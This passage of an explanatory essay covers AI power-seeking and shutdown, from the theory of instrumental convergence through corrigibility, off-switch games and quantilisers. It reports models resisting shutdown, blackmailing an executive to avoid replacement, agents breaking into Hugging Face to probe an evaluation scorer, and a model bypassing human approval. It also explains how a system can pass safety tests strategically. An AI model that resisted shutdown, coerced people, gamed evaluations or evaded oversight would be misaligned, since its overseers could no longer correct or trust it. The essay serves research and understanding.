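These proofs assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that behaves perfectly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents rarely do. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and do not prove that agents would take power from people.

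*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to agents that don't behave perfectly. Its results cover any decision-making method that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, provided that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can make it choose different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained systems will tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward used in training. They often don't. For example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, even though reaching the coin had earned it all its reward in training.

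### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Bostrom inferred that because power would help most agents, most agents would probably pursue it. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he says, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people. Thorstad argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is much harder to establish than the claim that power is useful.

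The simple model can include a penalty for failed resistance. Suppose each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, and an agent that resists shutdown succeeds with probability p. If it fails, people shut it down anyway and undo some of its work, which leaves it with 0.5 less utility than accepting shutdown would. Resisting is worthwhile only if the best alternative's utility exceeds that of shutdown by more than 0.5 × (1 − p)/p.

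| Chance that resistance succeeds | Probability that resisting is worthwhile, n = 3 | Probability that resisting is worthwhile, n = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 69% | 93% |
| 50% | 27% | 49% |
| 40% | 8% | 24% |
| 33% or less | 0% | 0% |

An agent with a one-in-three chance of successfully resisting shutdown never tries, although shutdown is almost never its favourite outcome. This supports Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing. But the agent holds back only because it is weak, and it stops holding back as it becomes more capable. If a failed attempt left the agent no worse off, even a tiny chance of success would make resistance worthwhile.

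One could reply to Gallow that acquiring power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims the downsides will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. The penalty of 0.5 is an assumption of this kind. The penalty for resisting would be much larger for an agent that hated conflict, while an agent that cared only about paperclips would count only the paperclips it lost.

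### How to compare amounts of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, defends a modest version of the convergence claim. He represents an agent's position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it improves on the other in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it.

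Most real choices are harder to rank. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One action lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which gives a utility of 0 to one terrible outcome and 1 to the rest, has an expected utility of 1 from the first action and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which gives 1 to one wonderful outcome and 0 to the rest, has an expected utility of 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The agents disagree about which action gives them more useful power, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing something about its goals.

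Tarsney thinks this problem matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive under almost any utility function. He thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The predictive value of the convergence claim therefore depends partly on how large a lead one system could gain.

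One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any other suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way, which is the case the risk argument is about.

### Developers don't choose goals at random

Thorstad objects to the theorems much as Belrose and Pope objected to counting arguments. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system that can learn about morality from reasonably good training data may be very unlikely to end up with most of the goals the theorems count.

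He also imagines Dreamland, a huge network of states in which an agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. This may seem absurd because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, the number of states isn't what matters, and counting states can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

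This is a good objection to treating the number of states as a forecast. But an agent can have a reason to stay on regardless of the number of states. It only needs something left to do that it values more than being off, such as finishing a task.

Tarsney accepts that real systems' goals may be far from random and that training may make systems unlikely to seek power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power should worry people. Developers select goals for more than harmlessness. Companies want agents that keep working for days and get past obstacles, and a system that cares about finishing long tasks has more reason to avoid interruption than one with a randomly chosen trivial goal. Training could therefore make power-seeking less or more likely than the simple model implies.

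### Short-term and limited goals, and goals about conduct

Gallow gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to invent new technology or hoard resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. The agent would still have a reason not to let anyone switch it off on the way home. A short deadline therefore removes most of the reason to accumulate power but leaves a reason to avoid shutdown until the job is done. Longer jobs allow more time for accumulated power to become useful.

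Limited goals are less safe than they look, as the example of Mickey's broom suggested. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps checking that it has counted correctly. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each check finds and fixes 90% of the remaining mistakes. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent considers each check as bad as a 0.05-point drop in its chance of success, it stops after two, but if it sees no downside to checking, it never stops. A limited goal therefore limits the resources an agent seeks only if using them means giving up something the agent cares about.

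Goals about conduct could reduce power-seeking more directly. An agent might care about not deceiving people or not exceeding its authority, and so refuse power that would help with its other goals. Tarsney admits that such preferences would mean we can't be certain that an agent will seek power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the overall tendency to seek power might remain. But developers know something about their systems, because they train them to respect limits. How far this training helps depends on whether the system cares about the limits themselves or only about avoiding the consequences of breaking them.

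### Why good behaviour in tests is limited evidence

A weak system with the wrong goal has reason to scheme because, as *AI risk* points out, it can't achieve its goal if people turn it off. Similarly, the agent in the table above would resist shutdown if it had a 90% chance of success, but accepts shutdown when its chance is one in three. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation is useful. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more digits, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal hadn't changed.

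Suppose that developers think a system is equally likely to have the intended goal or a wrong one, and that a system with the intended goal passes their safety test 99% of the time. If a system with a wrong goal passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the goal is the intended one from 50% to 83%. But if a system with a wrong goal understands what the testers are looking for and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

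Tests remain very useful for finding faults that a system isn't hiding, and a failed test is strong evidence that something is wrong. A system can pass a test for strategic reasons only if it has a goal that extends beyond the test, understands its situation, and is skilled enough to act consistently. Developers can therefore rely less on good behaviour in tests as their systems become more capable.

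### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models resist being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the research group Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. In one early version, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In later tests, the highest rate for any model was 97%.

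These results fit instrumental convergence, since a model that is switched off can't finish its problems. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the models received conflicting instructions and prioritised the task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models they tested stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

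Palisade found that some models still resisted shutdown when explicitly told not to interfere, so ambiguous instructions may not fully explain the resistance. Models resisted more when the wording suggested that their survival was at stake. But they were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was moved from the user's message to the developer's general instructions, which we would not expect if they simply had a fixed desire to survive or to finish the task.

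Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies for serious misbehaviour. In one fictional scenario, a model managed a company's email and had the goal of promoting American industry. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

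When Anthropic then varied the scenario, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. This is evidence that current models can find and act on harmful instrumental plans that nobody suggested.

The blackmail experiment is only weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The scenario left the model few other ways to achieve its goal and put the compromising information right next to the threat, so the model may have been continuing the story it seemed to be in. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it said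 it was a test. If believing it was being tested caused this difference, tests that a model recognises could seriously underestimate its misbehaviour. However, the model may also have called the situation a test more often in runs where it was already inclined to behave well.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began with a test, but it involved a real company. METR investigated independently and reported in August that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

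According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits Bostrom's account quite closely, because information about the scorer would help an agent with almost any goal that depended on its score. Breaking into another company was a way to get that information, so the agents didn't need to value power for its own sake to do it.

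The incident is not a clean test of instrumental convergence, because nobody chose the agents' goals in advance and varied them. Training might have rewarded similar tricks so often that the agents repeated them out of habit, without reasoning that access would be useful. Some agents may have joined because others on the board had already started. The situation also did not lead every agent to attack, since about 500 did not join.

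None of these explanations makes the agents easier to supervise. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

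## Off switches, tool-like systems and limited optimisers

OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they had done. A more capable system with a wrong goal might prevent people from stopping it, so researchers have looked for designs that stay safe even if the goal isn't exactly right. Much of this work is aimed at making a system accept shutdown. Other proposals let only people act, or make the system optimise less.

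### Corrigibility

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint that it was turning against people. He thought this would only slightly hinder a superintelligence, which would first take control of the explosives or the person.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the property that would make the detonator useful. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them. In particular, it:

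- tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them
- does not deceive or manipulate its programmers
- repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault
- makes sure that people can still correct it after it modifies itself, and can correct any new systems it builds.

Programmers could try to get this behaviour by adding penalties to the goal, for example for deception or for blocking the off switch. But the system would still gain from misleading them, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to work against the heating coil. They wanted a system with no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the off switch.

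"Corrigibility" analyses a simple case in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. Suppose it expects a utility of 100 from normal work. If it expects only 60 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects 150, it has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

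### Paying an agent not to care

Utility indifference, a method that Armstrong developed, removes both incentives by making the two cases equally good for the agent:

utility if nobody presses the button = U_N

utility if somebody presses it = U_S + f

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Here E means the average the agent expects, given its first action. The compensation f makes up the difference between the two cases, so in the example where shutting down gives 60, f is 40. The agent will then give up no utility to change the chance that someone presses the button. If someone presses it, the agent still shuts down, because its first action has already fixed f and shutting down gives it the most U_S.

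Unfortunately, the compensation also removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button takes slightly more effort, and that machines which ignore it would cause a disaster in a shutdown:

| Software | U_N if nobody presses the button | U_S if somebody presses it | f | Utility after a press |
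|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent makes machines that ignore the button because this gives it one more point whether or not anyone presses the button. The disaster lowers U_S, but f rises by the same amount. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice however small the gain and however large the loss in U_S.

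The agent also has a reason to press the button when it gets bad news. In another example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The agent gets that amount as compensation when the button is pressed, so it receives 10 after tails too and builds the arm. A more dangerous agent might commit itself to causing damage whenever things go badly, so that people switch it off.

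Shutdown is also hard to define. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved even this simplified problem.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's goal. People would let it shut down in return for useful work. If it escaped their control and reached its off switch, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The danger is that an agent that can't reach the switch could threaten or manipulate the people who can. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

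### The off-switch game

An agent might have a positive reason to keep its off switch if it thought people would use the switch to correct its mistakes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

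Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

act immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

defer to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

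Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4, and if e is any higher, the robot does better by acting without permission. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, as here, the robot stops deferring once the human is more likely to be wrong than the robot is. So a robot that is 99% sure of its action would override a human who makes mistakes 2% of the time.

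Sometimes people would want a robot to override them. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong about what people want will also override them, just when they most need the off switch. Designers could make the robot less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only by deferring. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

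Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the robot learns about human values in the wrong way. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The robot might investigate whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and then resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. As with Dewey's proposal, designers still have to specify what counts as evidence about human values.

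Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful about agents that respond to requests. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that would rather keep running might likewise prefer to stop once people ask it to, either because it cares about their wishes or because an urgent request suggests that something is badly wrong. Thorstad argues that theorems predicting that agents will resist shutdown must also assume that the agent misunderstands or barely cares about what people want. That is a fair criticism of the theorems, but a company still needs good evidence that an agent respects requests before it can rely on that respect.

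The evidence from current models is mixed. Thorstad describes later shutdown tests like Palisade's, in which an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions reduced its resistance to 2%. Clear instructions therefore work well in this harmless task, but a 2% failure rate would be alarming in a system that could do serious damage.

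### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under several standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down will try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers shutting down will try to cause it. The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if it likes the two outcomes exactly equally, and the smallest improvement to either outcome would make the agent prefer it.

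Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids this by dropping the assumption that small improvements always matter. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants an agent to treat runs of different lengths this way, and to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Together with some other conditions, this makes the agent do as well as it can for each possible length, while ignoring how likely each length is.

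In his example, the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown uses up resources that would have made one:

| Plan | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it an expected 1.8 paperclips, compared with 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because, for each run length it considers, resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip. It allows shutdown even though its goal is worthless to people.

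The argument holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for at least one run length and better off for none. Thornley discusses some exceptions. The agent might happen to build its factory on top of the off switch, though having several switches could guard against this. Or it might treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips if it survives instead of two. It might then resist, but Thornley argues that it would put very few resources into resisting and would probably fail. He also worries about agents that build other agents, but points out that the easiest way to do this is by copying themselves, and that the copies would behave the same way.

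In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to choose run lengths at random. An agent gets less reward each time it repeats a run length, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before, so its best strategy is to randomise. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that collect coins in a grid, where a button delays shutdown. On new grids, these agents collected 74% of the coin value available for the run lengths they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for conventionally trained agents. A small language model trained this way chose to delay shutdown in 436 of 1,000 test questions, while the conventionally trained version did so in all of them.

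Cullen and colleagues then gave the language model 100 scenarios in which it could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The conventional version did so 91% of the time and the new version 47%. This is a large improvement, but the new version still fell short of ignoring the chance of shutdown entirely. The option that kept human oversight yielded more for any given run length, so an agent that fully ignored that chance should have chosen that option every time.

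Thorstad objects that the method can make agents much less useful. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. The agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in five steps. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay tax because you will have more money whether or not you go to jail, which ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

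Thornley argues that such agents can still plan ahead when they can't be sure how long they will run. Suppose one investment pays $1 now, and another pays $3 later if the agent is still running. If the agent adds up the payoffs from a short run and a long run without weighting them by probability, it gets $2 for the first investment and $3 for the second, so it chooses the second. Thorstad's objection is stronger where people need the agent to keep itself running. A delivery robot of this kind might use no resources to avoid an accident that would destroy it.

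*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. In its model, a human sends the machine a shutdown instruction along with their other preferences, and the preferences about shutdown and about the task must not depend on each other.

### Tools that recommend and do not act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting a simpler option, AI built as a "tool". As *Tools versus agents* quotes him, a tool works out which action would maximise some quantity, then describes that action, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an "agent" makes the same calculation and carries out the action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives his example of Google Maps, which was much better than he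 was at planning routes but had no utility to maximise. A driver who dislikes its route can ignore it.

If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, it might suggest two plans, one to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. People could read both and choose the second.

Yudkowsky replied that year that this works for routes because people know what makes a route good and can easily check one. A plan to cure all diseases would have far more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool would have to select which ones to report. To do that well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, which brings back the problem of describing human values. A tool that searches for the highest-scoring plan could also recommend one with a harmful side effect that nobody notices.

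*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists other problems with systems that only answer questions. Such a system might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or give answers that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. These problems arise only if the system has a goal that extends beyond the present answer. Karnofsky's tool is designed without such a goal, though training might accidentally produce one. Physical and software confinement can limit what a system affects, but it doesn't improve the system's goals, and people still have to decide whether to act on its answers.

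The essay's main argument is that companies will build agents, meaning systems that act, even if tools are safer, because agents are more useful. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which takes a machine one second to do and a person one minute to approve. An agent finishes in under two minutes, while a tool and its user need more than an hour and a half. An agent can also learn by trying things and seeing what happens.

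This argument has held up well. Thornley notes that by 2025 AI agents could click, type and search on a user's computer. Anthropic has since delegated a growing share of its research to AI.

But Karnofsky was right that the same system can often either suggest actions or take them. A programmer can ask a language model to suggest a change to some code, or let it make the change, test it and continue. People can keep the approval step for decisions where a mistake would be serious. This works only if the model does not bypass that step, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in tests.

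In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI might develop as a collection of services that each do particular tasks, and that researchers had wrongly assumed superintelligence would be a single agent with a utility function. With separate services, people could get most of the benefits without building one machine that pursues its own goal across the whole world. But separate systems don't always stay separate, as OpenAI found when hundreds of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

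### Good enough, with little side effect

If people do build agents, they could make them optimise less. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Suppose we tell the powerful spam filter from earlier to let through no more than 2,000 messages on average. Sorting the mail lets through 1,400, and shutting down the internet lets through 1,000. Both plans are acceptable, and nothing in the goal favours the harmless one. A satisficer is safe only if it happens to consider a safe plan first, or has some other reason to choose one.

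An impact penalty supplies such a reason by subtracting something for every change the agent makes to the world:

score = progress on the task − λ × impact

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Doing nothing* usually counts as zero impact. Suppose an agent has three plans:

| Plan | Progress | Impact | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
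| Careful plan | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Drastic plan | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50 | −200 |

With λ at 3, the agent chooses the careful plan. If λ is too low, it chooses the drastic one, and if λ is too high, it does nothing. If the agent becomes more capable, so that the drastic plan achieves 1,000 with the same impact, no value of λ makes it choose the careful plan. It chooses the drastic plan when λ is below 20 and does nothing when λ is above 20. A penalty that works well on a weak agent may therefore fail on a stronger one.

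Designers also have to define impact. The agent can still do harm through any kind of change they leave out, but if they count every change equally, the penalty discourages curing a disease as much as causing one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* develops a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve various other goals. This discourages the agent from gaining power, and designers don't need to list everything people value, but they still have to choose the other goals and the strength of the penalty.

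### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation by choosing partly at random. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the idea in 2016. Designers start with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and the probability of each. The quantiliser ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

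Narrowing the choice to a share q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So, provided that harm is never negative,

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

If q is 1%, expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. This limit holds even if the score is badly wrong and nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The guarantee weakens as the quantiliser becomes more useful. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic:

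| Share of actions kept (q) | Average score | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 118 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 127 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 134 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 140 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 149 | No guarantee |

Lowering q from 1% to 0.01% raises the average score by 13 points and the possible risk a hundredfold. The limit on risk applies to each choice separately, so a quantiliser with q = 1% that makes 10,000 independent choices could have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

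A quantiliser is most useful when good actions are fairly common and harmful ones are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents that might tamper with their rewards. Its agent explores until it has found many ways of getting a high reward, then picks one at random. If a cleaning robot has found 99 honest ways and one that involves putting a photograph in front of its camera, it has a 1% chance of choosing the photograph. A maximiser would choose the photograph if it scored highest. But choosing at random doesn't help if most of the high-scoring options involve tampering.

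The ordinary actions also have to be safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* studies quantilisers, among other agents, using a starting set in which every outcome is equally likely. Most of those outcomes may require staying on, so these quantilisers can still tend to avoid shutdown. A starting set based on human behaviour would be much safer, but would rarely include a solution to a problem that no human can solve. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser would need a very small q to have a good chance of finding it, and the guarantee is worthless when q is that small.

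*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that nobody knows where to get a trustworthy set of actions or how to choose q. Lowering q may keep improving the results until the system suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilisers, so if it helps design the next AI system, that system may not have the same limit on its optimisation.

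## Whether today's AI systems are the optimisers the argument describes

Quantilisers and impact penalties are restraints for a machine that would otherwise pursue its goal as hard as it could. Many early writers expected capable AI systems to behave this way whatever their design. They reasoned that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants, and that a very capable agent would presumably stop doing so.

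### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers, and it starts with a cup of cocoa and £10.

| Trade | Drink afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Cocoa | £10.00 |
| Swaps cocoa for coffee | Coffee | £9.99 |
| Swaps coffee for tea | Tea | £9.98 |
| Swaps tea for cocoa | Cocoa | £9.97 |

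The agent now has the same drink as before but 3p less, and a trader could take the whole £10 in 1,000 swaps. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than cocoa, and cocoa a higher number than tea.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

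- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The drinker breaks this condition.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

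An agent that breaks one of these conditions will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none. The "coherence argument" is that sufficiently advanced agents won't do this, so they will act as if they maximise expected utility. Its proponents usually inferred from this that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown.

### What the theorems leave open

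The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. For example, a broken vending machine that does nothing but hum is a perfect maximiser of a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it hums and 0 to every other history, yet the machine is harmless. Even the drinker might be getting what it wants if it enjoys swapping, just as people pay for a merry-go-round ride that leaves them where they started.

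The money pump therefore works only if we already know that the agent cares only about drinks and money. An agent that cares about the state of the world in the distant future has reason to gather power, but the theorem doesn't imply that a capable agent must care about the distant future.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems that people had cited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't involve losing strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

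Completeness matters most here, because an agent without it can't be an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. A trader could try to exploit this by getting the person to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave them a dollar worse off.

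They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can think ahead.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence. He does not argue that advanced machines will obey these conditions, and his arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness.

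In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith doubts that avoiding money pumps matters much in practice, because charisma and energy seem to help people succeed far more than immunity to clever sequences of bets. Pressure to remove every inconsistency might therefore be weak. An agent can also have consistent preferences at each moment without pursuing one goal over time. For example, someone who refuses to lie today, even though this will lead them to tell five lies next week, isn't minimising lies, but that alone doesn't let anyone pump money out of them.

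These replies defeat the claim that mathematics alone makes capable agents dangerous, but they leave a more practical argument standing. People who want a machine to run a company or a research project for months need it to keep its plans consistent, detect when they fail and try something else. A commenter in a forum discussion of coherence makes this point about the hope for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose inhabitants would have to pursue long, complex goals together to do anything useful. This argument predicts that machines will be consistent about the tasks people set, which is a much weaker claim than that they will have one fixed goal for the whole future.

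### Goertzel's objection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and agreed that machines could go far beyond human intelligence, probably within years of reaching it. But he argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw every intelligent system as a reward-maximiser, and so mistook the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general.

Goertzel preferred an account by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as "open-ended". On this view, a mind organises itself while interacting with a changing world, and it outgrows its earlier goals. Goertzel concluded that if AI develops like this, the danger looks smaller and the future is uncertain, as it always has been. He also complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often showed that a terrible outcome was possible and then wrote as if it were likely.

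He was right that the argument depends on the system's design. But a system that outgrows its goals could outgrow harmless ones too, so open-endedness doesn't make it safe. It also matters which designs AI companies chose, and they ended up combining several.

### How companies make a language-model agent

A language model begins as a neural network that reads some text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Developers adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is

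−ln(probability given to the correct token)

which is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about what people want. But it can't improve its score by changing anything in the world, because the text already exists. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe such a model as a dynamical system and not an optimiser. Each token affects what follows, but nothing has trained the model to steer towards a result.

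Developers next train the model to follow instructions. They show it good answers to imitate, then reward it for answers that people prefer, often using the kind of reward model that Gao and colleagues studied. This stage already involves some reinforcement learning, but the reward usually depends on how a single answer looks to a judge, not on what happens when someone acts on it.

Finally, developers use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a weight:

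weight = its reward − average reward of all the attempts

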